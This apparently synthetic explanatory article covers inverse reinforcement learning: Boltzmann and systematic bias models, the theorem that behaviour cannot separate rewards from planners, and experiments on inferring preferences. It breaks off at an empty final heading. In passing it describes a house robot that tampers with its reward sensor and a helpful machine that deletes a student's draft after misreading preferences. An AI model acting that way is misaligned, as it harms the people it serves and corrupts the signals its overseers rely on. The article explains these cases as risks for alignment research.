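# Assuming universal human biases or learning them for each population in inverse reinforcement learning

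## How preferences are inferred from behaviour, and where biases enter

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods that infer what someone wants from what they do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a goal as a numerical score and a computer searches for behaviour that scores well. For many tasks, nobody knows how to write the score. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of cleaning a table, which is easy to demonstrate but hard to put into a formula. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, posed the inverse problem, which is to start from optimal behaviour and find the score it maximises. The largest application Rawat and Rust know of is a model of route choice fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips, which infers how travellers weigh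 traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery.

People often act suboptimally. For example, they put off work they care about or keep smoking when they want to stop. IRL on human data therefore needs a bias model, which describes how people's choices depart from their aims. Some researchers assume one model for everyone, while others learn the model from data, sometimes separately for each population. The choice matters most when the inferred preferences will steer a powerful system, and Steinhardt and Evans note that Stuart Russell and others have proposed IRL as a way for AI systems to learn human values.

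### Rewards, policies and planners

The usual setting for IRL is a Markov decision process, a simplified world that moves in steps. It has five parts:

- a set of states S, the situations a person can be in;
- a set of actions A;
- a transition function T(s′|s,a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- a reward function r(s,a), a number for how much the person gains by taking action a in state s;
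- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which shrinks rewards that arrive later.

For a driver, the states are the positions of the cars, the actions are movements of the wheel and pedals, and T describes the physics of the road. In IRL, the observer knows the environment and has to infer the reward function r, which represents the person's preferences.

The observer sees a policy, π(a|s), which gives the probability that the person takes each action in each state. An observer who watched forever would learn this policy perfectly, but nothing else.

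A person who makes no mistakes acts on the value of each action, Q(s,a), which obeys the Bellman equation:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ T(s′|s,a) max Q(s′,a′)

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, and the maximum over the actions a′ available there. In words, an action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted worth of the best continuation. Real people do something else, and IRL researchers put whatever they do into a planner, a map from reward functions to policies:

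policy = planner(reward)

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) model behaviour as the output of a planner given a reward, where the planner contains all of a person's rationality and biases. The observer sees the behaviour and wants to infer the reward. They proved that behaviour alone cannot determine both the reward and the planner, so the planner has to come from another source.

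### Random error: Boltzmann rationality

Most IRL work fills the gap with Boltzmann rationality, the assumption that better actions are exponentially more likely:

π(a|s) = exp(β Q(s,a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s,a′))

The sum runs over all available actions a′. The constant β measures how reliably the person picks better actions. When β = 0 the person chooses at random, and when β is large they almost always take the best action.

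If soup is worth 2 to someone and a sandwich is worth 1, then with β = 1 the chance that they choose soup is e²/(e² + e¹), or 7.39/10.11, about 73%. With β = 5 it is above 99%. An observer who sees soup chosen 73% of the time can work out that β times the difference in value is about 1. A difference of 1 with β = 1 fits, and so does a difference of 0.2 with β = 5. The observer can tell from the data that the person prefers soup, but the inferred strength of that preference depends on the β the observer assumes.

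Even the order of a person's preferences can be reliably inferred from their choices only if their errors really are random. Under the Boltzmann formula, a person always chooses the better of two options more than half the time. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes a person who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. For any positive β, an observer using the formula concludes that this person prefers smoking, and each further day of data strengthens the conclusion. Random error is still the default assumption. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) both describe standard IRL as assuming optimal choice plus noise.

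### Systematic error: three biases

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) models systematic biases as changes to each term of the Bellman equation, which describes how a planner values its options. Distorting the transition function can make a person too optimistic or lead them to overrate their control over chance. Changing the reward can make them fear losses more than they value gains, and changing the discounting can make them short-sighted.

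Present bias belongs to the discounting. Under the standard exponential rule a reward t steps away gets the weight γ^t. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, point out that this is the only rule under which a person never reverses a ranking merely because time has passed. People do reverse them. A common description is quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999), in *Doing It Now or Later*, write in a form equivalent to

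U = u₀ + b(γu₁ + γ²u₂ + …), with b below 1

where u₀ is what the person experiences now and everything later takes an extra cut of b. (Economists write b and γ as β and δ; their β has nothing to do with Boltzmann's.) Take γ = 1 and b = 0.9. An offer of $110 tomorrow is worth 99 today, so the person takes $100 now. Move both payments thirty days further off and they are worth 99 and 90, so the person plans to wait for the $110. A related formula, hyperbolic discounting, gives a reward t steps away the weight 1/(1 + kt) and produces the same kind of reversal.

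Behaviour also depends on whether people foresee their own bias. In an example from O'Donoghue and Rabin, someone must write a report on one of four Saturdays and miss that day's film. The films are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 to them, in that order, and b is one half. Without present bias they would write the report in week one. A naive person, who expects to be free of the bias from next week on, compares losing 3 now with half of 5 later, and waits. They compare 5 with 4 in week two and 8 with 6.5 in week three, so they keep waiting and miss the best film in week four. A sophisticated person also waits in week one, but knows in week two that another delay will last until week four. They count that loss as 6.5, so they write the report in week two and miss the film worth 5. An observer who does not know the naive person's taste in films and assumes no bias would conclude that their favourite film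 was the one they least wanted to see.

Prospect theory, due to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, covers choices under risk. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, value an outcome x as a gain or a loss from a reference point:

v(x) = x^0.88 for gains, and v(x) = −λ(−x)^0.88 for losses, with λ = 2.25

The multiplier λ is loss aversion. In their experiment the median subject would accept even odds of losing $100 only when the possible gain reached $202. Probabilities bend too. A stated probability p enters the decision as

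w(p) = p^c / (p^c + (1 − p)^c)^(1/c)

with c at 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. A 1% chance of winning then counts as about 5.5%, and a 99% chance as about 91%. The median subject valued a 1% chance of $200 at $10, five times what it pays on average. An observer who left out the weighting might put that down to a love of gambling.

These constants are medians from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, and later estimates of λ are lower. Healthcare Economist's *Kahneman and Tversky's Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion* (2024) lists pooled figures of 1.31 for financial lotteries and 1.49 to 1.73 for consumers' choice of brands. A 2024 meta-analysis found a value above those figures but below 2.25, so an IRL method that adopts prospect theory has to choose which value of λ to use.

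In myopic planning, the simplest of the three, the planner gives full weight to rewards within n steps and ignores later ones. With n = 2, a walker goes to a prize of 1 that is one step away but never heads for a prize of 10 that is five steps away. The walker prefers the larger prize but doesn't plan far enough ahead to take it into account. Kim and colleagues tested a version of this on people steering a simulated pedestrian through traffic, keeping one reward function and letting the planning depth change with the situation. Their model's top prediction matched people's next action 65% of the time, compared with 55% for the standard method.

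### One missed deadline, several preferences

Steinhardt and Evans ran a small simulation that isolates the effect of the bias model. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious paper. Working lowers her utility by 1, finishing raises it by an unknown reward R, and each day of delay lowers it slightly. She waits until the last possible day to do the work.

Without bias or noise, Alice would have started on day one or not at all. When the observer's model allows only optimal choice plus noise, the observer is nearly certain after six days of waiting that R is too small to justify the work, meaning that Alice does not care about the paper. When she then finishes it, the model can explain the whole sequence only as very noisy behaviour. The estimate of R jumps back to roughly the initial guess, and after nine days the observer has learned almost nothing about what Alice wants. When the model also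 allows hyperbolic discounting, the observer never concludes that Alice is indifferent, because a hyperbolic discounter who cares about the paper might also procrastinate.

Allowing for a bias helps only if it is the one the person has. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month ahead, expects it to take two weeks, loses sleep over it and still misses the deadline. If the student has the planning fallacy, the habit of underestimating how long tasks take, then they wanted to finish on time and misjudged the work. An observer who assumes hyperbolic discounting instead may infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing. Shah and colleagues add that a helpful machine with that belief might delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again. An observer who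 treats the student's mistakes as random noise cannot tell whether the student had hoped to finish earlier or later.

### Two separate questions about the bias model

Researchers who reject plain Boltzmann choice must decide whether to assume a bias model or learn it, and whether to use the same model for everyone or let it differ between people or populations. These decisions are independent, though discussions often conflate them. A team can learn a single bias model from data and apply it to everyone, or assume different constants for different countries without learning them.

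Methods also differ in how much of the human model they learn. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, keep the Boltzmann formula and learn only β. They give people a known goal, record how well those people pursue it, and choose the β that best explains the record. Evans and colleagues assume that time-inconsistent people discount hyperbolically, and infer the strength k, the noise level and whether the person is naive or sophisticated, together with the preferences. In one of their examples, a person eats at a doughnut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once, and the inference still gives a 59% probability that the person prefers the café. Shah and colleagues go furthest by training a neural network to act as the planner, without building in any named bias.

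| | One model for everyone | Differs by person or population |
|---|---|---|
| Form and constants assumed | Boltzmann choice with β = 1, or loss aversion of 2.25 for all | Constants set in advance for each group |
| Form assumed, constants fitted | One β or one planning horizon fitted to everybody's data | A β, discount rate or planning depth for each person or group |
| Form learned | One neural-network planner trained on pooled data | A planner trained wholly or partly on each group's own data |

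A universal bias model uses the same form and constants for everyone, whether the constants come from the literature or are fitted to pooled data. A compromise is to assume that everyone has the same kind of bias but fit its strength separately for each person or group. Existing methods already take several of these approaches. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), on training AI models from people's ratings, cites work that fits one global β, work that varies β between raters and work that learns the decision procedure itself. Kim and colleagues cite one method that fixes a single planning horizon across all the data and another that estimates a discount rate for each person.

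The compromise needs a lot of data even when its form is right. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) proves that choices can in principle reveal both factors of quasi-hyperbolic discounting, but finds that realistic samples give precise estimates only of their product. Splitting the sample by population leaves less data for each estimate.

A further difficulty with population-specific models is that groups may differ in their rewards as well as their planners. If one country saves less than another, its people may care less about old age, or they may care just as much but have a stronger present bias. A method that assumes the same reward function for every country will attribute the whole difference to bias, and one that assumes the same planner will attribute it to preference. Choosing among the cells of the table therefore depends on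 how much harm a wrong bias model does, whether populations differ in their biases, and whether such differences make the inference harder or easier.

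## Why behaviour alone cannot separate rewards from biases

A low savings rate could reflect a preference or a bias, and the same ambiguity arises for all behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that an observer can explain any behaviour with any reward function, given a suitable planner.

### Any reward fits any behaviour

Their setting favours the observer, who knows the environment and the person's complete policy π, so further watching adds nothing. A planner p and a reward function R are compatible with π if p(R) = π, meaning that someone with that planner and reward would behave exactly as this person does. The observer has to choose among the compatible pairs.

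Theorem 1 of "Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" states that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p gives p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that outputs π for every reward function. The theorem also states that any planner capable of producing π does so for at least one reward function. Observing π therefore rules out no reward functions, and it rules out only those planners that could never produce π.

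Suppose Sam spends the day at a desk and the evening at a party, and can smoke or refrain in either place. Sam refrains at the desk and smokes at the party. On the everyday account, Sam would rather not smoke anywhere but gives in at parties. The same behaviour also fits these accounts:

- **Indifferent planner, zero reward.** Sam wants nothing, and the planner outputs Sam's habits regardless.
- **Greedy planner, reward for whatever Sam does.** Each action Sam takes earns 1 and the alternative earns 0. The planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward, so Sam is perfectly rational.
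- **Anti-greedy planner, penalty for whatever Sam does.** Each action Sam takes earns −1, and the planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward. Sam gets everything wrong.
- **The everyday account with its signs flipped.** Sam wants to smoke everywhere, but the planner picks the worse action at the desk.

| Account | Desk: refrain | Desk: smoke | Party: refrain | Party: smoke | What the planner does |
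|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Best action at the desk, smokes at parties |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Ignores the reward |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Highest immediate reward |
| Anti-greedy | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | Lowest immediate reward |
| Flipped everyday | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | Worst action at the desk, smokes at parties |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy pairs degenerate because anyone can build them from the policy without knowing anything else about the person. All five accounts predict Sam's behaviour perfectly, but they imply very different actions for a machine designed to help Sam. On the everyday account, the machine should hide the cigarettes before the party. On the greedy account, it should bring them to the party, and on the anti-greedy account, it should offer them at the desk and take them away in the evening.

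### How much a wrong guess can cost

When a machine acts on the wrong reward function, the regret is the total reward it could have earned for the person minus what it did earn. Armstrong and Mindermann take their bound on regret from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which studies machines with faulty reward sensors. In one example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and produces the maximum reading. If any kind of fault is possible, the robot can learn nothing about the true reward from the reading. In IRL, the planner corresponds to the faulty sensor, since it turns a hidden reward into observable behaviour.

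The proof pairs each reward function R, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, with its opposite, 1 − R. Suppose the machine acts for t steps. Under R, let M be the highest total it could earn, m the lowest, and G the total its chosen policy earns. Its regret is M − G. Under 1 − R, the same policy earns t − G and the best policy earns t − m, so the regret is G − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one of them is at least half of that. Since the evidence fits R and 1 − R equally well, no policy can guarantee a regret below half of the largest regret possible.

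Suppose a machine decides on each of ten days whether to supply Sam with cigarettes or withhold them. If withholding is worth 1 a day and supplying 0, a machine that always supplies falls 10 short of the best plan. If the values are reversed, a machine that always withholds falls 10 short. Alternating falls 5 short in both cases, and no plan has a better worst case. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a similar two-state example, in which the safest policy alternates between the states and gives up half the attainable value.

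The bound concerns the worst case. However long the machine observes Sam, it gets no better guarantee than it would by alternating, though a sensible guess about Sam may still turn out well. The bound also requires every reward function to remain possible, so it does not apply if some are excluded.

### Why a preference for simple explanations does not help

Unrestricted ambiguity of this kind is common in science and statistics. For example, infinitely many curves pass through any set of points, and statisticians choose among them by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this preference, known as Occam's razor, does not pick out the everyday account of Sam. Their argument has three steps, some stronger than others.

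They measure the complexity of a planner–reward pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. The shortest program for any compatible pair outputs a planner and a reward. Running that planner on that reward produces the policy π, and a few more lines of code turn π into a degenerate pair. For the indifferent pair, those lines define a planner that ignores its input and returns π, and a reward that is always 0. If the shortest compatible pair takes a million bits and the extra lines take a hundred, the indifferent pair takes at most 1,000,100 bits. The degenerate pairs are therefore always among the simplest. Armstrong said in a short talk that the simplest explanations of human behaviour tend to be ones like "humans are fully rational", which implies that every decision anyone has ever made was the best possible.

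If the planner-reward pair (p, R) is compatible with the policy, so is (−p, −R), where −p is the planner that treats every reward as its negative, because the two minus signs cancel. Adding the signs takes very little code, so a reasonable account of someone's preferences and its exact opposite have nearly the same complexity.

Both proofs hold only for programming languages in which the operations involved are short. Someone could design a language in which the program "0" stands for the everyday account of Sam and every other account is enormously long. Switching languages changes all complexities by at most a fixed amount, but that amount can be arbitrarily large, and there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore call the general claims semi-formal. They prove precise versions for any language in which the operations add no more than a chosen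 constant c.

The remaining step is a conjecture that any account people would find reasonable is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. Without it, the everyday account might itself be the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a reasonable account must describe biases in great detail. Anchoring, for example, is the tendency for irrelevant numbers to sway a judgement. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to state how strong this effect is for each person and each product, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people disagree about what is rational, between and within cultures, so choosing one account takes information that the behaviour does not contain. They also point out that thousands of years of effort have not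 produced a simple rule for telling preferences from mistakes.

These arguments leave room for doubt. The details of anchoring show that a reasonable account is long, but the shortest description of human behaviour may be just as long, since it includes the same details. Disagreement may also add less to the length than it seems to, because picking one account from a list of a thousand takes only ten bits. In the reviews published by NeurIPS (2018), which accepted the paper, one reviewer objected that the draft assumed reasonable accounts were complex without justifying it. The reviewer accepted the authors' explanation and raised the score, but still thought that the regret bound added little to what Everitt and colleagues had proved and that the real contribution was the result on simplicity.

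The sign-flipped pair makes the conjecture less important. Even if the everyday account were the simplest, its opposite would be only a few bits longer. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves the probability, so three extra bits would leave the opposite with one-eighth the probability of the everyday account. Further observation would never lower that ratio, because both accounts predict the same behaviour. In another description language, the opposite might be shorter.

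A machine that acts on someone's behalf needs the right division between reward and planner, because it is supposed to serve the reward and correct for the planner. Physics has a similar ambiguity. It explains events by laws and starting conditions, and one could always replace the laws with a list of everything that happens. This is not a problem for a physicist who only wants to predict observations, because any division that gives the right predictions will do.

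Changing the measure of complexity doesn't solve the problem either. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the indifferent pair is still among the simplest when the measure also counts running time. The greedy and anti-greedy pairs are too, if the planner is allowed to read the reward function's source code. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex, as some people have suggested to them, excludes all three degenerate pairs, but an observer could then use the indifferent pair in some states and the greedy pair in the rest.

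### How this differs from ordinary reward ambiguity

IRL researchers knew long before this theorem that behaviour does not determine a unique reward, even when the planner is known. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two causes. Representational unidentifiability comes from the choice of units, since multiplying all rewards by a positive number, or adding the same constant to each, never changes the best action. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states are equivalent to 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, so treating them as the same is harmless. Experimental unidentifiability arises because a person's behaviour in one environment may not reveal which of two rewards they have. Amin and Singh prove that an observer who can choose the environments can eliminate it with a few experiments, provided the person acts optimally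 in each one.

Potential-based shaping is a less obvious source of ambiguity. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and define a new reward

r′(s,a,s′) = r(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

With γ = 1, this could mean a bonus of 5 for entering a café and a penalty of 5 for leaving it. More generally, the added terms cancel along any path except for −Φ of the starting state, which the person's actions don't affect. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) that shaping preserves the optimal policy and that, apart from rescaling, no other change to the reward is guaranteed to do so in every environment.

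Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly how much freedom remains in a single environment. They assume a version of Boltzmann choice in which the person maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness, with the size λ of the bonus known to the observer. For any function v that gives a value to each state, exactly one reward function produces both the policy π and those values:

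r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) − γ Σ T(s′|s,a) v(s′) + v(s)

The policy does not constrain v, so the observer can choose it freely. If Sam's choices were noisy in this way, the reward would consist of four numbers, one for each action in each place. The policy would contain only two independent probabilities, so two of the four numbers would remain free.

Cao and colleagues prove that observing the same person under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, determines the reward up to a constant. But if the reward may depend on the next state, no change in the transition function can rule out shaping, as *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) confirms. This does little harm, because the shaped reward and the original have the same optimal policies in all those environments. In a single environment, the policy still determines the reward only up to shaping and changes in situations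 the person never reaches. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this result to much more general state and action spaces.

Observing behaviour in new environments does not remove the ambiguity between rewards and planners. If an observer watches Sam in a thousand environments, the observer can treat them as one large environment by making "which environment Sam is in" part of the state. Sam's behaviour across all thousand is then a single policy, so Theorem 1 still applies. New environments help Amin and Singh only because they fix the planner by assuming optimal behaviour, and Cao and colleagues only because they fix it by assuming a known form of noise.

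### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an IRL method needs normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what counts as a preference or a mistake. Observation cannot supply these. One example is "Sam's smoking at parties is a lapse." Another is "People act nearly optimally when driving," which implies that most of what drivers do is intended. Armstrong and Mindermann connect this to David Hume's argument that no description of how things are can establish how they ought to be without a further premise.

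Probability theory leads to the same conclusion. To judge how well a reward R explains a policy π, a Bayesian observer has to average over planners:

P(π|R) = Σ P(π|R,p) P(p)

P(p) is the probability the observer assigns to each planner before seeing any data. Without it, the left-hand side is undefined. The observer can supply it, for example, by fixing p at Boltzmann choice or by spreading the probability over several biases.

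People often agree when they judge each other's preferences and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann note that the theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines. They infer that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and do not come from observation. On this view, Sam's friends agree that the smoking is a lapse partly because they already share ideas about what counts as a lapse.

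The inference is sound but limited, because agreement could come from shared upbringing as easily as from human nature. The same paper cites a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. People who agree may also share a mistake, so agreement shows that an assumption is common but not that it is correct.

### Replies to the theorem

The AI researcher Paul Christiano had described the underlying difficulty in 2015, without a theorem. In his "easy goal inference problem", an observer has unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and must find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano considered the problem wide open. Machine learning normally improves a model by making its predictions more accurate, but a perfectly accurate model of a person would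 also reproduce their mistakes. To do better than the person, a machine needs to know which parts of their behaviour to discard, and more accurate predictions don't provide that information.

Christiano also points out that the difficulty is mild when the task is driving from one place to another, because people behave roughly rationally and a simple model of their errors is roughly right. He doubts that this would hold for designing a city or running a company. The theorem is compatible with the successes of IRL on narrow tasks because a weak and fairly safe assumption about the planner is enough for those tasks.

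Few people want lung disease, so an observer can give the flipped account of Sam a low probability from the start. But that low probability is itself a normative assumption, and the data cannot correct it. If the observer begins by thinking the everyday account nine times as likely as the flipped one, the ratio will still be nine to one after a million observations. Observation can help when the assumptions allow only accounts that predict different behaviour. Evans and colleagues, for example, could estimate the strength of a person's hyperbolic discounting because they had already assumed its form.

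Asking Sam directly provides new evidence, but the observer still has to decide how far to trust the answers. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research finding that people's reports of their values changed with the order of the questions, and that people overlooked their own biases. In an experiment on choice under risk, some participants changed their minds about which answer was rational after hearing an argument for the other one.

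Looking inside the person's head is a stronger reply, because the theorem covers only behaviour. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice decides to call a bet at poker. She may want the money and think her cards will win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and think his cards are better. If her algorithm estimates her chances from the cards, she seems to want the money. If it reads Bob's manner and calls when she expects to lose, she seems to want to flatter Bob. The algorithm can therefore distinguish motives that her action could not, but only if its variables mean what their names suggest. Establishing that for the signals in a human brain would take further assumptions. Even complete knowledge of an agent's algorithm can leave its reward function ambiguous. *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, a post by Armstrong, describes an agent whose entire program is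 to press one button until an outsider flips a switch, then press another, and gives three natural reward functions for it.

Resource rationality offers a more principled way to choose a planner. Its proponents explain many biases as sensible shortcuts that make the best use of limited time and mental effort. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that the idea could in theory identify which planners are likely, but they think it would be extremely difficult to apply in practice. They also think that explaining biases by the conditions in which people evolved assumes that human goals are roughly what evolution selects for. Christiano similarly argues that the most likely principled answer to what the brain optimises is something like reproductive success, which most people would not want a machine to pursue for them.

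Later work has narrowed the theorem's scope or added to the list of assumptions, without overturning it. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as a result about learning the reward and the planner together from a single stream of data, with a preference for joint simplicity. It therefore does not rule out methods that use a second source of information. *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9* describes one such method, which Armstrong proposed later. It takes simple comparisons that people make within their own mental models of a situation and combines them into a single utility function. The rules for combining them are normative assumptions that someone has to specify.

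The idea that each person has one reward function is also an assumption. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that people often weigh several competing aims and may find two options incomparable. A survey or experiment that forces them to choose hides this, and the observer then infers a complete ranking that they may not have.

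Pooling people's choices can also hide mistakes. Suppose half of a group picks tea when the menu offers tea, coffee and juice, but switches to coffee when juice is unavailable. The other half does the reverse. Everyone is inconsistent, yet half the group chooses tea and half chooses coffee from each menu, as if each person had always preferred the same drink. *Irrational Random Utility Models* (2024) proves that a population's choice data can look perfectly rational even when some of its members are not. The fewer limits the analyst places on what irrational people might do, the larger the irrational fraction can be.

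Every way around the theorem adds information that behaviour does not contain, so researchers must choose which assumptions to make even when they learn biases from data. In a universal bias model, the assumptions are an explicit list of biases and constants that count as errors for everyone. A learned planner also needs assumptions, and Shah and colleagues assumed either that people were close to optimal or that the rewards for some tasks were known. With several populations, the observer must also assume something about what the groups have in common. Given such assumptions, the observer can learn a great deal from data, but if the assumptions are wrong, more data of the same kind may only make the observer more confident in the wrong reward.

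## The case for assuming one bias model for everyone

Supporters of bias models specified in advance accept that an observer must make assumptions about the planner, and they take theirs from psychology. Decades of experiments have described many biases, often with a formula. A researcher who builds such a formula into the planner only has to estimate a few numbers from the data, such as how steeply a person discounts the future. A handful of choices can be enough to narrow those down, whereas a method that starts without a formula has to learn the whole planner.

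A formula also lets a computer work out exactly what a person with given preferences and a given bias would do. Chan and colleagues point out that Shah and colleagues gained little from their learned planner, which Shah and colleagues attributed to neural networks being more brittle than exact planning. People can read a formula and correct it, too. Any bias model makes some normative assumptions, and a critic who thinks a certain choice is not a mistake can find the part of the formula that treats it as one.

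### Inferring preferences, beliefs and biases together

Evans and colleagues put this into practice with simulated people who walk around a small grid looking for lunch. The walkers discount hyperbolically, multiplying a utility d steps away by 1/(1 + kd). Each restaurant gives one utility on arrival and another a step later, so a doughnut can be tempting at first and disappointing afterwards.

Suppose k = 1. A doughnut is worth 10 on arrival and −6 a step later, and a meal at the vegetarian café is worth 4 on arrival and 6 a step later. Without discounting, the café is worth 10 in total and the doughnut 4. The short route passes the doughnut shop after five steps and reaches the café after seven. At the start, the doughnut counts as 10/6 − 6/7 = 0.81 and the café as 4/8 + 6/9 = 1.17, so the walker sets out for the café. At the door of the doughnut shop, the doughnut counts as 10 − 6/2 =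 7 and the café, two steps further on, as 4/3 + 6/4 = 2.83, so the walker goes in for the doughnut.

Alice is naive, so she expects to walk past the shop. Beth is sophisticated, so she foresees the temptation and takes a longer route that avoids the shop. If that route takes nine steps, she still values the café at 0.95 at the start, which is more than she values the doughnut.

The walkers can also be wrong about which restaurants are open. Each assigns a probability to every restaurant being open and updates it based on what they see. Beth's detour passes a noodle shop, and if that shop is closed, perhaps she wanted noodles and did not know it was closed.

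To infer what a walker wants, the observer runs the model backwards with Bayes' rule:

P(person | actions) ∝ P(actions | person) × P(person)

The model describes a person by five things: the utilities of the restaurants, the beliefs about which are open, the type (no discounting, naive or sophisticated), the discount constant k, and the amount of random error. The computer uses a grid of possible values, plans a route for every combination, and calculates how probable the observed steps would be. Combinations that make those steps likely gain probability.

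Evans and colleagues use the same hyperbolic formula, Boltzmann form of random error, and two ways of predicting one's own future choices for everyone, with a uniform prior over a limited range for each unknown. They infer all five components for each person, so strictly speaking, their model has a shared form with fitted parameters. None of its constants comes from an experiment on people.

The observer can infer from Alice's single walk that she either chooses very randomly or is naive. If she is naive, she must value the café more than the doughnut, because she headed for it, but not by enough to resist the doughnut. A model without time inconsistency infers that the person who eats doughnuts twice and at the café once prefers doughnuts, and it treats the café visit as noise. The 59% probability that the full model gives to the café rises further if the observer initially considers large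 random errors unlikely.

To check whether such inferences are reasonable, Evans and colleagues gave the same walks to human judges:

- They told 120 people that the walker knew the area and had chosen the café before. For both Alice's and Beth's routes, these judges gave their highest ratings to explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it.
- Another 71 people, without that background, wrote their own explanations. Their three most common kinds matched the three that the model scored highest, and false beliefs and plain preferences came ahead of time inconsistency.
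- A further 50 people judged the three lunches, and 54% inferred a preference for the café.

The last figure has a margin of error of 7 points, so it is compatible with an even split. Agreement with human judges also cannot show what a walker really wants. Evans and colleagues name an alternative standard and more realistic tasks as priorities for later work. The project had a much larger aim. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Researcher Owain Evans* includes the question of whether this approach could let an AI learn all of human values.

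### Why a known bias can reveal more than rationality

Chan and colleagues found that a biased person's preferences can be easier to infer than a rational person's when the observer knows the bias.

In their simplest case, a person chooses between an action worth θ, which is some positive whole number, and an action worth 0. A rational person always takes the first action, so the observer learns nothing about the size of θ. A Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 takes it 73% of the time if θ is 1, 88% if θ is 2 and 95% if θ is 3, so an observer who watches for long enough can read θ from the frequency. Chan and colleagues measure this by mutual information:

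I(θ; π) = H(θ) − H(θ|π)

H(θ) is the observer's uncertainty about the reward before seeing the policy π, and H(θ|π) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. In this example, the rational person's policy carries no information about the reward, while the Boltzmann person's carries as much as possible. But the observer has to know β to extract that information.

Systematic biases can have the same effect. Chan and colleagues tested this in simulation, because an experimenter cannot assign a bias to a volunteer or look up the volunteer's true reward function. They generated 20 random worlds with ten states and two actions each. Three states had rewards, each with four possible values, giving 64 possible reward functions. They simulated eight kinds of irrationality at various strengths, including Boltzmann noise, optimism, hyperbolic discounting and two forms of short-sightedness. The observer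 knew the kind and strength of the irrationality, watched up to 30 steps, and calculated the exact probability of each reward function.

For seven of the eight biases, the observer inferred the reward more accurately from a biased person than from a rational one at one or more strengths of the bias. Optimism helped most. The exception was a bias modelled on prospect theory, which compresses large rewards and gives losses extra weight. These comparisons use the most helpful strength of each bias, and many other strengths, especially extreme ones, made the inference less accurate. The experiment therefore shows that a known bias can help, but not that people's actual biases usually do.

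A driving simulation illustrates the reason. A driver has to merge between two slower cars while trying to keep up speed, and an observer must infer which of four weights the driver puts on speed. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges in much the same way whatever the weight. One who plans only three or five steps merges if the weight is low, but overtakes by going off the road if it is high.

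| Driver's planning horizon | Observer's log loss | Information gained |
|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 0.690 | 0.696 |
| 5 steps | 0.824 | 0.562 |
| 7 steps | 1.383 | 0.004 |

The log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the observer assigns to the true weight, averaged over trials. Guessing among four weights scores 1.386, so the observer learned almost nothing from the most far-sighted driver. A score of 0.690 corresponds to a probability of about one half.

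Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot. They stress that an observer needs a precise model of the bias to benefit from it, and that a wrong model can leave the observer worse off than making no inference at all. For supporters of stated models, this result is a reason to model the psychology accurately, since an observer who treats a bias as noise loses information and makes errors.

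### Prospect theory in language-model training

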